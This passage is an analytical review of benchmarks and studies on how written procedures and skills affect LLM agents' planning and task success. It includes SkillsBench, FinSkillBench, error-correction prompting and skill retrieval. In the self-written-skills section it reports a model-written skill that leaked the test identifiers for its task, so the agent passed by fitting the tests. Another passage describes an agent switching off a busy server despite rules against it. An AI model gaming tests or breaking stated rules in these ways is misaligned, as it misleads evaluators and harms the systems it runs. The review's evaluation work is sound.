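Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hierarchies for the block puzzles and the soldier game from the problem description, an account of the agent's actions and two sample entries. These hierarchies worked better than none, but the results were mixed compared with the hand-coded ones. Hsiao and colleagues think the model's versions tend to be less specific.

The printed versions for the soldier game support this. The hand-coded hierarchy has the agent sort the units into three groups, choose a strategy for each, and then write the moves for one group at a time. Gemini's has the agent "plan strategy" and then write all the actions. The problem description, which every agent could read, already suggested grouping the units, but Gemini didn't turn that into tasks.

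For the blocks, the hand-coded instruction is to unstack everything, so the agent doesn't have to judge which blocks to move. In Gemini's hierarchy, the agent moves only the misplaced blocks to the table, which can give shorter plans. However, it has to work out which blocks are misplaced, and a block in the right place on top of a misplaced one still has to move.

Gemini also included a task in the soldier game that the verifier can't properly check. The task's intended effect is that the agent has read the request, but the verifier checks only the request file, which is the same whether or not anyone has read it. A person who knew the system would probably have left this task out. However, two model-written hierarchies are too few to show how models generally write procedures. Later benchmarks compare expert-written and model-written skills on more realistic work.

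### Correcting the first wrong step

Another way to supply knowledge is to wait for the model to make a mistake and then correct that step. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, tested this on several puzzles. In the simplest, the model has to find a route on an 8×8 grid between two rooms separated by a wall with one doorway.

The model writes its reasoning as if it were the output of a program whose code is hidden. One function in this program lists the legal moves from a given cell. During training, ordinary code checks the model's route up to the first illegal move. If the model tries to walk east through a wall from cell (3, 4), the code adds an example to that function's description, showing that only north and south are legal there. It ignores everything after the illegal move, because the model's position is no longer defined. On the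 grid puzzles, the code can also correct an earlier move that was legal but not on a shortest route.

After 60 training problems, the prompt stays fixed and the model solves new problems without any checking. These are the results for DeepSeek V3 on 100 new problems:

| What the model received | Only legal moves | Reached the goal legally |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and a map | 16% | 0% |
| 20,000 characters of solved routes | 21% | 9% |
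| A majority vote over five attempts | 59% | 45% |
| The program format, no corrections | 40% | 33% |
| The program format, about 2,000 characters of corrections | 89% | 89% |

Kumar and Cohen argue that a complete route shows that a plan works but not why each step is legal. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the advantage of corrections over routes in two ways. The program format alone raised success from 0% to 33%, and the solved routes didn't use that format. The system also chose which routes to show by the distance between start and goal, regardless of where they lay on the grid, so a chosen route could pass through none of the cells the model needed to know about.

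A further experiment, with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a 10×10 maze, tested whether it matters that corrections address the model's actual mistakes. With a map, the model succeeded 57% of the time when given corrections of its first error and 51% when given correct examples from random cells. Without a map, it succeeded 30% and 8% of the time, respectively. Correcting actual mistakes therefore matters most when the model can't get the information elsewhere.

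Success in the maze also depended on the source of the corrections. It was 55% with corrections from the exact simulator, but 35% when a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied them. Randomly corrupting half of the simulator's answers also reduced success to 35%. The model's corrections still helped, but they added its mistakes to the prompt as well as its knowledge.

Legal moves don't always lead to the goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, the corrected model made only legal moves in 46% of attempts but solved the puzzle in just 20%. Pushing the box into a corner is legal, but the box can never come out. A correction that lists the legal moves from one position doesn't identify which of them would trap the box.

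### Testing general planning advice

Many popular methods for improving agents contain no knowledge of the task. They prompt the model to reason step by step, criticise its own draft, or explore several options. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates six such prompting strategies and three agent designs on four models, with 50 tasks for each combination and 1,800 attempts in total.

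The models read each task in English, while a hidden formal version of the rules checked every action. Ten of the tasks were impossible. Models using the prompting strategies wrote a complete plan before anything ran. The agents acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any time, but one illegal action ended the attempt.

In one task, the agent must move all traffic onto one server and switch the other off. The correct plan has four steps: detach a batch of traffic from the second server, attach it to the first, attach a waiting batch to the first as well, and switch off the second. An agent that starts by switching off the second server fails at once because that server is still carrying traffic.

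The table shows how many of the 40 solvable tasks each model completed with some of the methods. Plan-and-Solve is the closest of these to a model-written hierarchy, because the model first writes four to ten subgoals of its own. Tree of Thoughts explores several partial plans and keeps the ones the model rates highest.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
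|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 17.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| ReAct agent | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |

None of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is only weak evidence that the methods don't work, because with 40 tasks a prompting strategy had to gain at least 25 percentage points to reach significance. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved nine tasks it had otherwise failed and failed one it had otherwise solved, which may well be a real improvement. The case against Tree of Thoughts is stronger, since it used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and did worse with three of the four models.

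The agents' low scores are more surprising, because an agent could have planned everything in advance and then carried out the plan within the step limit. It should therefore have been able to do at least as well as the same model writing a plan. Instead, agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an illegal action. Adding a critic didn't help, because it read the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state either.

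Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend having a program block illegal actions before they run, but leave open whether agents would recover from being blocked. In the power-grid tests, GPT-5.5 usually recovered when a prerequisite check blocked a call.

### Newer models

The four models in this test were old by 2026, and the researchers deliberately chose models that had not been trained in long reasoning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models 360 harder puzzles, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best automated planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per puzzle.

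On the block puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacked everything and rebuilt from scratch without being told to. This is the only strategy in the hand-coded block hierarchy, so giving the model that hierarchy would now help much less.

Some models still benefit from outside help with planning. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system that plans through PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. On four types of puzzle, the system raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%, but made no real difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved about 97%.

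Written methods can still beat both kinds of planner if a program runs them. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 block puzzles and the best automated planner solved 29. A program using methods like the five at the start of this section should solve all 45 almost instantly, because it needs at most four actions per block and doesn't have to search.

### From exact rules to incomplete ones

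In these puzzles, the rules in the prompt are enough to work out a correct plan. A procedure can save the model effort or keep it on track, but it can't add information the model couldn't have worked out. Such procedures should therefore become less useful as models get better at reasoning. In genetics or grid engineering, by contrast, a procedure may contain a population code or a local naming convention that a model couldn't work out by reasoning, so procedures may remain useful there even if they stop helping with puzzles.

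Puzzles also make checking unusually easy. The simulator encodes every legal move, so a plan that passes is correct, but a laboratory's rule engine can accept a centrifuge speed that is wrong for the experiment. Corrections for training are also easier to get for puzzles. Kumar and Cohen could use a program to get a correct answer for any position, while in cloud operations an engineer would have to supply it and might be wrong. They caution that their results don't show that the method works on open-ended tasks where the state or the conditions for an action are ambiguous.

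Failures on puzzles are more likely than successes to carry over to real work. An agent that switches off a busy server despite rules against it in its prompt can hardly be trusted to follow a rule that nobody wrote down. The models also recognised the task as impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks, although the description contained all the information they needed. When an agent faces a real fault outside its guide, even the engineer can't prove that the guide has no answer.

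## SkillsBench and the tests that followed it

Each system described so far had its own tasks and definition of success, so it's hard to compare how much the procedures helped. SkillsBench, a benchmark released in February 2026, applies one method to many fields. An agent attempts each task with only the instructions, and again with relevant skills installed.

The first release of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven configurations on 84 tasks from 11 fields, in 7,308 runs. A configuration is a model combined with a harness, the program that runs the agent loop, such as Claude Code or Codex. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, tested 18 configurations on 87 tasks from eight fields, in 9,396 runs.

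### One task, with and without its skill

In one task, the agent must use river-flow records from the US Geological Survey to identify which measuring stations are at risk of flooding. This requires estimating how rarely a flow of a given size occurs. The matching skill provides the statistical distribution the agency uses for this, Log-Pearson Type III, and the commands to fit it in SciPy, a Python library. Agents without it picked simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution. The pass rate in the June release was 1.9% without the skill and 68.5% with it.

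Every task has an instruction written by a person, a sealed-off computing environment with the data, a reference solution that proves the task is possible, and automatic tests. A run succeeds only if it passes every test. On a task about earthquakes, for example, an agent found the right earthquake but calculated its distance from the nearest plate boundary as 3,562 km instead of 3,878 km. The run failed because it passed only seven of the eight tests.

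A skill that contained the answer would invalidate the comparison, so Li and colleagues require each skill to cover a class of problems and ban file names, constants, expected outputs and exact commands taken from the task. An automated reviewer built on Claude Code searches each submission for such leaks before a maintainer reads it. The task instruction never mentions the skills, so the agent has to recognise from their short descriptions that they are relevant.

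The experiment tests the agent under three conditions: with no skill, so that it plans from general knowledge; with a curated skill that people have written and checked; and with a skill that the model writes itself before attempting the task.

### Results by field

In the first release, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, which Li and colleagues report as a gain of 16.2 percentage points. Self-written skills lowered it by 1.3 points in the five configurations tested with them. The gain from curated skills ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare.

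The healthcare figure rests on only two tasks, one about laboratory units and one about protein measurements. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review*, an analysis of the first release, points this out and adds that manufacturing, with the second-largest gain at 41.9 points, had three tasks. The June release groups the tasks into broader fields, and the differences are smaller:

| Field | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
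|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

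Li and colleagues think skills help less with code and mathematics because models see more of both in training. That fits the bottom of the table, but agents don't always gain more in domains where they score poorly without skills. They did worst without skills in finance and gained slightly less than average there, while in natural science they scored near the top without skills and gained the most.

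These averages also depend heavily on a few tasks. In software engineering, one task about caching in language-model servers went from 1.9% to 94.4%. Without that task, the field's average gain would be about 6 points instead of 11.6. Across the benchmark, the ten tasks with the largest gains account for nearly half of the total improvement, and the other 77 gained about 10 points on average. A new skill will therefore probably bring a smaller improvement than the headline average suggests, with a small chance that agents will reliably complete a task they almost always failed before.

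Li and colleagues also report a normalized gain, which measures how much of the possible improvement the skills achieved:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

For example, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness passed 51.5% of its runs without skills and 67.3% with them. It gained 15.8 points out of a possible 48.5, so g is about 0.33. MiniMax M2.7, a weaker model, gained slightly more in points (16.8), but it started at 18.1% and had 81.9 points left to gain, so its g is 0.21. Whether stronger models appear to benefit less therefore depends on the measure used.

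### Tasks that got worse

Skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks in the first release and on 13 of the 87 in June. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills and described three ways this happens.

Sometimes the skill recommends a heavier method than the task needs. For adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, the skill pointed agents towards elaborate optimisation when a simpler controller could have passed. In other tasks, such as scheduling exams and translating a program from Python to Scala, a general recipe replaced a better approach that the model would have chosen by itself. A skill can also require a tool that the agent can't debug. In one task, agents had to write a rule for Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic, to detect stolen data leaving a network. Agents that followed the skill could get stuck on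 errors in the required format before they had a working rule.

The losses in June were small. Each task had 54 runs per condition (18 configurations, three runs each), so the largest drop, 7.4 points, was four passes. The cruise control task lost three passes and the Scala task lost one. Some of these differences are probably chance, even if the agents' records show a plausible cause. The gains were larger, with 36 more passes on the flood task alone.

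Li and colleagues recommend that a skill specify when it applies and include a simpler fallback method. The incident-diagnosis SOPs had a similar weakness, since a general procedure that never mentioned logs kept a capable model from finding the evidence the logs contained.

### The number and length of skills

In the June release, skills raised scores by 18.0 points on tasks that came with one skill and 19.0 on tasks with two or three, but by only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra material adds overhead or contains conflicting advice.

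They also grouped the tasks by the total length of their main instruction files.

| Length of instructions | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 22 |
| Standard | 21.5 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 22 |
| Detailed | 14.5 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 38 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 5 |

The comparison is between different tasks, because nobody wrote both a short and a long skill for the same task. Experts may write more when a task is harder to explain, so the small gain could be due to the task rather than the length of the skill. The last row also has only five tasks. Still, the trend agrees with the genetics tests, in which a small model did better with two short documents than with five.

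A technical limit could also have contributed. Li and colleagues list a setting that keeps only the most recent 8,000 tokens of a run in the model's input. If this applied to every agent, a long skill could have pushed out much of the agent's earlier work, and agents with a higher limit might handle long instructions better.

The content of the most successful skills is a better guide than their length. In the skills for the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found scripts with sensible default settings, the correct data source and its peculiarities, and the exact file format that the tests required. An agent can't easily work out most of these details for itself. The file formats are less impressive knowledge, and Evaluating Evals suggests that some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than a better understanding of the work.

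### Skills written by the model

In June, Li and colleagues tested self-written skills more strictly. One agent studied the task and wrote a skill, using Anthropic's skill for writing skills. A second agent, with no memory of the first agent's reasoning, then used the new skill to attempt the task.

| Configuration | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
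| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Some self-written skills stated errors as fact. One task involves finding the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The model's skill said the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them, which made the answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warns against this assumption. However, the maintainers changed the test ten days later to also accept the millimetre interpretation, which suggests that the model's reading was defensible.

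The most successful self-written skill effectively leaked the answers to its task, which involved a web page whose layout jumps around. The model wrote the skill inside the environment it was studying. The skill listed the faulty components by name, along with the identifiers that the tests check for, so it is useless on any other web page. Claude Code passed every run with this skill and none with the curated one.

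It isn't clear why the pass rates fell so far. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second agent never looked at the self-written skill. This explains why the skill didn't help, but an agent that ignores a skill should do about as well as one that has none, not 11 points worse. The Codex and Gemini CLI skills were written in advance, so writing them can't have taken up the second agent's time. In Claude Code it did, because both agents worked within the same run.

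Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*, found no such fall on investment tasks. Their agents wrote one to three skills before answering and opened them in 97.7% of attempts, which makes the result easier to interpret. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.366 without any, a difference that could be due to chance. The attempts with self-written skills used about twice as many tokens. A model gains no information by writing down its own plan, whereas a curated skill can contain details the model lacks.

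In both tests, the model wrote a skill for a task it had not yet solved. A model might do better if it could practise, see which attempts fail and revise its instructions, as the self-improving Galaxy agent's developers hope.

### Whether any added text would help

A skill lengthens the model's input, and the extra text might help for reasons unrelated to its content, such as by prompting the agent to work more carefully. The ideal control is a placebo, a skill of the same length about something else. SkillsBench doesn't include one, and Li and colleagues list it among the comparisons needed in future work. The benchmark's self-written skills can't replace it, since many agents never opened them and some that did found wrong information.

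Other results make it unlikely that added text helps regardless of its content. In the power-grid tests, research papers on the right subject lowered GPT-5's pass rate, while worked examples raised it. Textbook passages didn't help with the bioinformatics exercises, and Kitware's small model improved far less when given a whole collection of facts than when given just the relevant one.

The SkillsBench results also suggest this, since the longest skills brought almost no gain. In one FinSkillBench task, agents extract standard figures from company filings, which they could already do fairly well with a tool available in every condition. The curated skill added text to the model's input but barely changed the score, which went from 0.681 to 0.678.

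The content of some skills also explains their effect. The flood skill names the distribution that agents otherwise got wrong, and an equally long skill about spreadsheets could hardly have led them to it. A placebo effect might still account for a few points of the average gain, but it would have to be surprisingly strong to account for most of it.

### How favourable the conditions were

SkillsBench was more favourable to skills than its leak rules suggest. Its acceptance criteria require that a task be much easier with skills, and the maintainers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. This is a sensible way to build a sensitive test, but it excludes many tasks on which skills have no effect. The average gain is therefore measured on tasks chosen partly because skills help with them.

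The benchmark's skills were also unusually good. Li and colleagues scored them for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and they averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Public skills can be poor. Among the files that Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gathered from GitHub for *SkillCenter*, a library of more than 200,000 skills, about 27% were near-duplicates, and some were unfinished templates that still contained the text "Insert overview text here".

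Evaluating Evals found that every skill file the reviewers examined had been added by the task's author, although according to Li and colleagues, contributors write skills independently of the benchmark. One skill, for comparing hedge funds' holdings, contained a script for the same quarters as the task, the second and third of 2025. It didn't give the answer, but it closely fitted the question. In June, this task had the third-largest gain in the benchmark, from 0% to 68.5%, though the maintainers may have changed the skill by then.

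The automatic tests also limit the kinds of work the benchmark can cover. A test can check a calculation or a file format, but not whether a lawyer is right that a contract clause is enforceable. The first release had no legal tasks, even though its organisers had named law as a priority.

*Evaluating Evals* concludes that the average gain in SkillsBench may be an upper bound. That seems right for an agent that takes its skills from a public library. But the figure may be a fair guide for a company that writes a skill for a report its staff produce every week, because that skill is made for the task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), from the University of Oxford, describes a benchmark that will compare hand-picked skills with those an agent selects from an installed library, but it doesn't report results yet.

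### Stronger models on SkillsBench

A first look at the two releases suggests that the gain from skills hasn't shrunk as models have improved. The average pass rate without skills rose from 24.3% in February to 33.9% in June, while the gain stayed almost the same, at 16.6 points. If skills mainly supplied what weaker models lack, the gain should have fallen.

However, the tasks changed in between. According to BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the page for the June release, the organisers set aside 14 tasks that needed passwords or didn't work with the test software. They had also corrected errors in the first version, according to the announcement reposted by onusoz (2026). *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the June tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found 79 in common, some of them altered. Selecting tasks on which skills help would also tend to keep the gain up.

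A comparison within the June release is more reliable, because every configuration attempted the same tasks. Dividing the 18 configurations into three equal groups by their pass rate without skills gives the following averages:

| Group | Pass rate without skills | Average gain in points | Average normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest six | 41.1–51.5% | 13.4 | 0.25 |
| Middle six | 29.9–36.0% | 19.2 | 0.29 |
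| Weakest six | 16.0–29.7% | 17.2 | 0.23 |

The strongest group of models gained the fewest points, but it also had the fewest failures left to fix. Normalized gains were similar across groups, meaning that skills fixed about the same share of each group's failures.

Averages hide large differences in how much models of similar strength gain from skills. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both did well without skills in OpenHands, but skills raised Opus 4.8's score by 8.4 points and GPT-5.5's by 15.8. The gain also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, and only 11.1 in OpenHands.

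Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reran the benchmark and included newer models (*SkillsBench*, 2026). By November 19, 2026, it listed scores with skills for 36 configurations, but showed the gain from skills for only ten, all between 17.6 and 25.4 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which ranked third with skills, gained 21.0 points, and Qwen 3.8 27B, which ranked 32nd, gained 19.0. Vals AI concludes that skills helped both strong and weak models.

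The ten gains appear in descending order and are probably the ten largest, so they can't show how much a typical model gained. If they are the ten largest, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which aren't listed, each gained less than 17.6 points. That would be consistent with a somewhat smaller benefit for the strongest models.

Of the ten models whose gain Vals AI shows, three also ran in the June release with the same harness. MiniMax M3 and Grok 4.3 gained two to three points more in the reruns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 points, compared with 13.6 in June. Its score with skills was similar both times, at 49.1% and 47.2%, so the larger gain comes mostly from a lower score without skills in the rerun. This difference of about eight points between two runs of nearly the same experiment suggests that small differences in gain are a poor basis for ranking models.

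Scores with skills have risen more slowly since the spring. According to the organisers' announcement, the best score rose from about 36% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to 67% with GPT-5.5 (May 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.1 had 61.6% on Vals AI's board and the leader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had 69.8%, which still leaves about three runs in ten failing.

### FinSkillBench

FinSkillBench tests skills in a single field, investment management. Bek and colleagues gave nine models 12 kinds of task, such as building a portfolio, estimating losses in a market crisis and assessing the quality of a company's earnings. Curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528. These averages exclude Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that scored zero in every attempt, mostly because it ran out of turns.

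The comparison favours the skill by design, because agents without it also lacked the finance tools, including the program that calculates an optimal portfolio. For example, choosing the best mix of 30 stocks requires a 30-by-30 table of how their returns vary together, and small rounding errors in its 900 numbers change the answer. The curated skill came with a tested script that received all 900 numbers at full precision.

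The gains were larger where the skills gave agents a tool they lacked. On the simplest portfolio task, the score rose from 0.247 to 0.719. Scores rose by 0.278 on portfolio tasks as a whole and by 0.218 on risk tasks, but by only 0.054 on the analysis of company accounts, where the agents already had a tool for querying the filings. The portfolio and risk gains measure the combined effect of a calculator and its instructions. The gain on company accounts is probably closer to the value of a written procedure by itself, although that skill also came with scripts.

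Among the capable models, the weaker ones tended to gain more. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.330 to 0.735, while GPT-5.4 rose only from 0.430 to 0.520 and ended up well behind the older model. But the ranking was very different when Bek and colleagues repeated the test with the same skills and tasks in another harness, Hermes Agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.490, about four times its gain in the first harness (0.125), and GLM 5.1 gained 0.383, up from 0.011. The gain evidently depends on how well a model works with a particular harness, as well as on what the model already knows.

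The average gain in Hermes Agent was 0.325, twice the gain in the main experiment. The runs without skills covered only the first 20 tasks of each kind, so the two averages contain different mixtures of tasks. Giving the three areas the same weight in both would raise the gain to about 0.37. Bek and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between the harnesses comes from how Hermes Agent loads the tools.

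### Tasks generated from the skills

A benchmark with hand-written tasks can cover only a small share of the skills that people use. For *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills, had agents write the tasks instead. The agents generated roughly 1,000 tasks from the contents of about 500 public skills, mostly for software work. The researchers then tested 19 configurations with and without the skills.

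A language model scored each solution on two 100-point scales. Goal completion measures whether the solution does what the user asked for. Instruction following measures whether it uses the methods and conventions in the skill. The overall score combines the two.

One skill explains how to replace *huggingface-cli*, an outdated command for downloading and uploading AI models, with its successor, *hf*. The task is to repair an old script. The agent gets 10 points for instruction following if it checks the user's identity with the exact command *hf auth whoami*, and another 10 if the old command's name appears nowhere in the script. An agent without the skill doesn't see these criteria and tends to lose the points by using the old command.

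The instruction-following criteria come from the skill's own text, so the skill is almost certain to raise that score. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement is "expected by construction". They also told the agents that the skills were relevant, which removed the risk that an agent would overlook them. Across the 19 configurations, instruction following rose by about 25 points on average, but goal completion rose by only 5.5.

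The results by field partly agree with those of SkillsBench. Media processing and security were among the three areas with the largest gains in both tests, but scientific work, which gained the most in SkillsBench, was near the bottom here. Shaposhnikov and colleagues suggest that the type of skill matters more than its subject. Skills that set out a definite workflow, such as the steps for trimming a video, changed the agents' work more than skills that offered general principles, such as advice on good testing.

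### Gains by model

The table lists all the models in the June release that ran in OpenHands, ordered from strongest to weakest without skills. The last four columns give each model's gain in points. FinSkillBench's gains are from its main experiment and have been multiplied by 100. The gains from Shaposhnikov and colleagues are for the overall score.

| Model | SkillsBench without skills | SkillsBench, June | Vals AI rerun | FinSkillBench | Shaposhnikov and colleagues |
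|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 15.8 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 8.4 | – | – | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 11.1 | – | – | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 7.1 | – | – | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 19.0 | – | – | 18.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 13.6 | 21.2 | 12.5 | 22.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 20.6 | – | – | 7.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 25.7 | – | 1.1 | 20.3 |
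| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 11.5 | – | – | 14.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 23.3 | 25.4 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 17.2 | – | – | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 23.2 | – | – | 18.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 22.8% | 18.8 | 21.3 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 16.8 | – | – | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 4.1 | – | 19.1 | 13.0 |

The columns measure different things, so only comparisons within a column are fair, but a model's rank often changes between columns. Kimi K2.6 had one of the larger gains on SkillsBench but the smallest of the listed models on the tasks generated from skills. GLM 5.1 had the table's largest gain on SkillsBench but almost none in finance. A team that wants to know how much a skill will help its own agent has to run the agent with and without the skill.

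The weakest models gained little in most of the tests, since a model needs some ability to follow a procedure before a better one can help it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 4.1 points on SkillsBench, although it did better in finance. Nemotron 3 Nano, the weakest model that Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested, gained 5.5, and Phi-4 gained nothing in FinSkillBench. The two smallest models in the power-grid tests failed most queries even with expert workflows and checks.

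Above that level, the smaller models in a family tend to gain more. Shaposhnikov and colleagues found gains of 18.9 points for GPT-5.4 nano, 14.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 13.9 for the full GPT-5.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.7 points and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 16.2. As on SkillsBench, normalizing the gains changes the comparison. Opus 4.8 started at 76.6 out of 100 and gained 69% of the points it was missing, while Haiku started at 64.4 and gained 55%.

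Skills can let a cheaper model replace a more expensive one. In the June release, GLM 5.1 with skills passed 58.4% of its runs, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 without them. Such comparisons are a little unfair, because anyone who has the skills can give them to both models. GLM 5.1 still scored higher when both models had skills, because Opus 4.8 reached only 54.1%. MiniMax M2.7 with skills also beat the newer MiniMax M3 without them, by 34.9% to 29.7%, but M3 rose to 53.0% with skills.

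The kind of benefit a skill provides may also change as models get stronger. Without skills, Opus 4.8 already scored 93.3 for goal completion on the generated tasks, but only 59.8 for instruction following. Skills raised goal completion to 97.5 and instruction following to 88.0. The model could usually do the job without skills, but often not in the way the skill's author wanted. A model can't work out which of two valid commands a company prefers just by reasoning better, so the gain in instruction following is likely to last even as models need less help to finish the work.

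## Finding the right procedure in a large library

Most of the tests so far gave the agent either a suitable procedure, as SkillsBench does, or a small set to choose from, such as PowerDAG's 50 exemplars. A company's library may hold hundreds of procedures, and a public library may hold tens of thousands, so the agent has to find one that fits, recognise that it fits, and adapt it.

### From supplied skills to searched ones

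In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gain from skills remains when the agent has to do this work itself. They collected 34,198 skills from open-source projects and ran three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times per task under each condition. The table lists the conditions from most to least favourable, with the reported pass rates.

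| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, and the agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% | – | 33.7% |
| Agent searches a library that includes the curated skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a library without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
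| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain over having no skills shrank from 20 points to 3. The largest single drop, 7.7 points, came from adding irrelevant skills to the curated ones. Claude loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when it had no others, and in 31% when irrelevant ones were added. Having to search for skills reduced the gain by only another 3.4 points, so recognising a useful skill from its name and description was at least as hard as finding it.

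Loading more skills isn't enough either. Kimi loaded at least one skill in 86% of its runs with the curated set, compared with 62% for Claude, but it did no better when it had to load them all.

A library without a suitable skill seems to have made little difference. Once the curated skills were removed, Claude still scored 3 points above its baseline, or about eight of the 252 runs per condition, while Kimi fell about five runs below its own baseline and Qwen about two. All three differences could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' suggestion that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models.

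The curated skills are hard to replace because they fit their tasks closely. For the task of counting flood days at river stations, for example, three skills together supplied the method for downloading water levels, the web address of the flood thresholds and the counting code.

How the agent searched made a large difference. A single search with the task description put 47.0% of the curated skills in the top five results. The share rose to 63.1% when Claude could rephrase its query and inspect the candidates, and to 65.5% when it could also search by keyword and in the skills' full text. With keyword search alone, Claude found only 26.6%. *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark with 4,392 test queries, also found that off-the-shelf search models struggle with large skill libraries.

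*SkillBrowser* (2026) describes a search tool that returns nothing when no skill in a library of 26,262 meets an explicit requirement of the task.

### Adapting a skill to the task

Liu and colleagues recovered part of the loss by having the agent rewrite the skills it retrieved. The agent reads the task and the skills, attempts a solution, and judges that attempt without access to the official tests. It then combines the useful parts of the skills into new ones and uses those for the real attempt.

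In one task, the agent had to split a neural network across several processors. It found a skill that explained how to divide the network's weights but not how to pass gradients, the signals used in training, between processors. A second skill contained the missing programming pattern, but the agent didn't load it, and its code failed with more than one processor. After the agent merged the two skills, its code passed every test.

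On SkillsBench, rewriting raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%, close to the 51.2% it reached when given the curated skills. When the library didn't contain those skills, the rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Rewriting can combine knowledge from several skills, but it evidently couldn't add knowledge that none of them contained. Kimi's score fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because it incorrectly identified which skills had helped.

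The same method worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no curated skills. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills, and 65.5% after adapting them. Slightly more than half of the improvement came from the adaptation, though some of that gain may be due to the practice attempt, since Liu and colleagues didn't test an agent that practised without skills.

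Improving each skill in advance, without knowing the task, takes less work because it only has to be done once. But it helped less, raising Claude's score to 42.0% on SkillsBench and 63.3% on Terminal-Bench.

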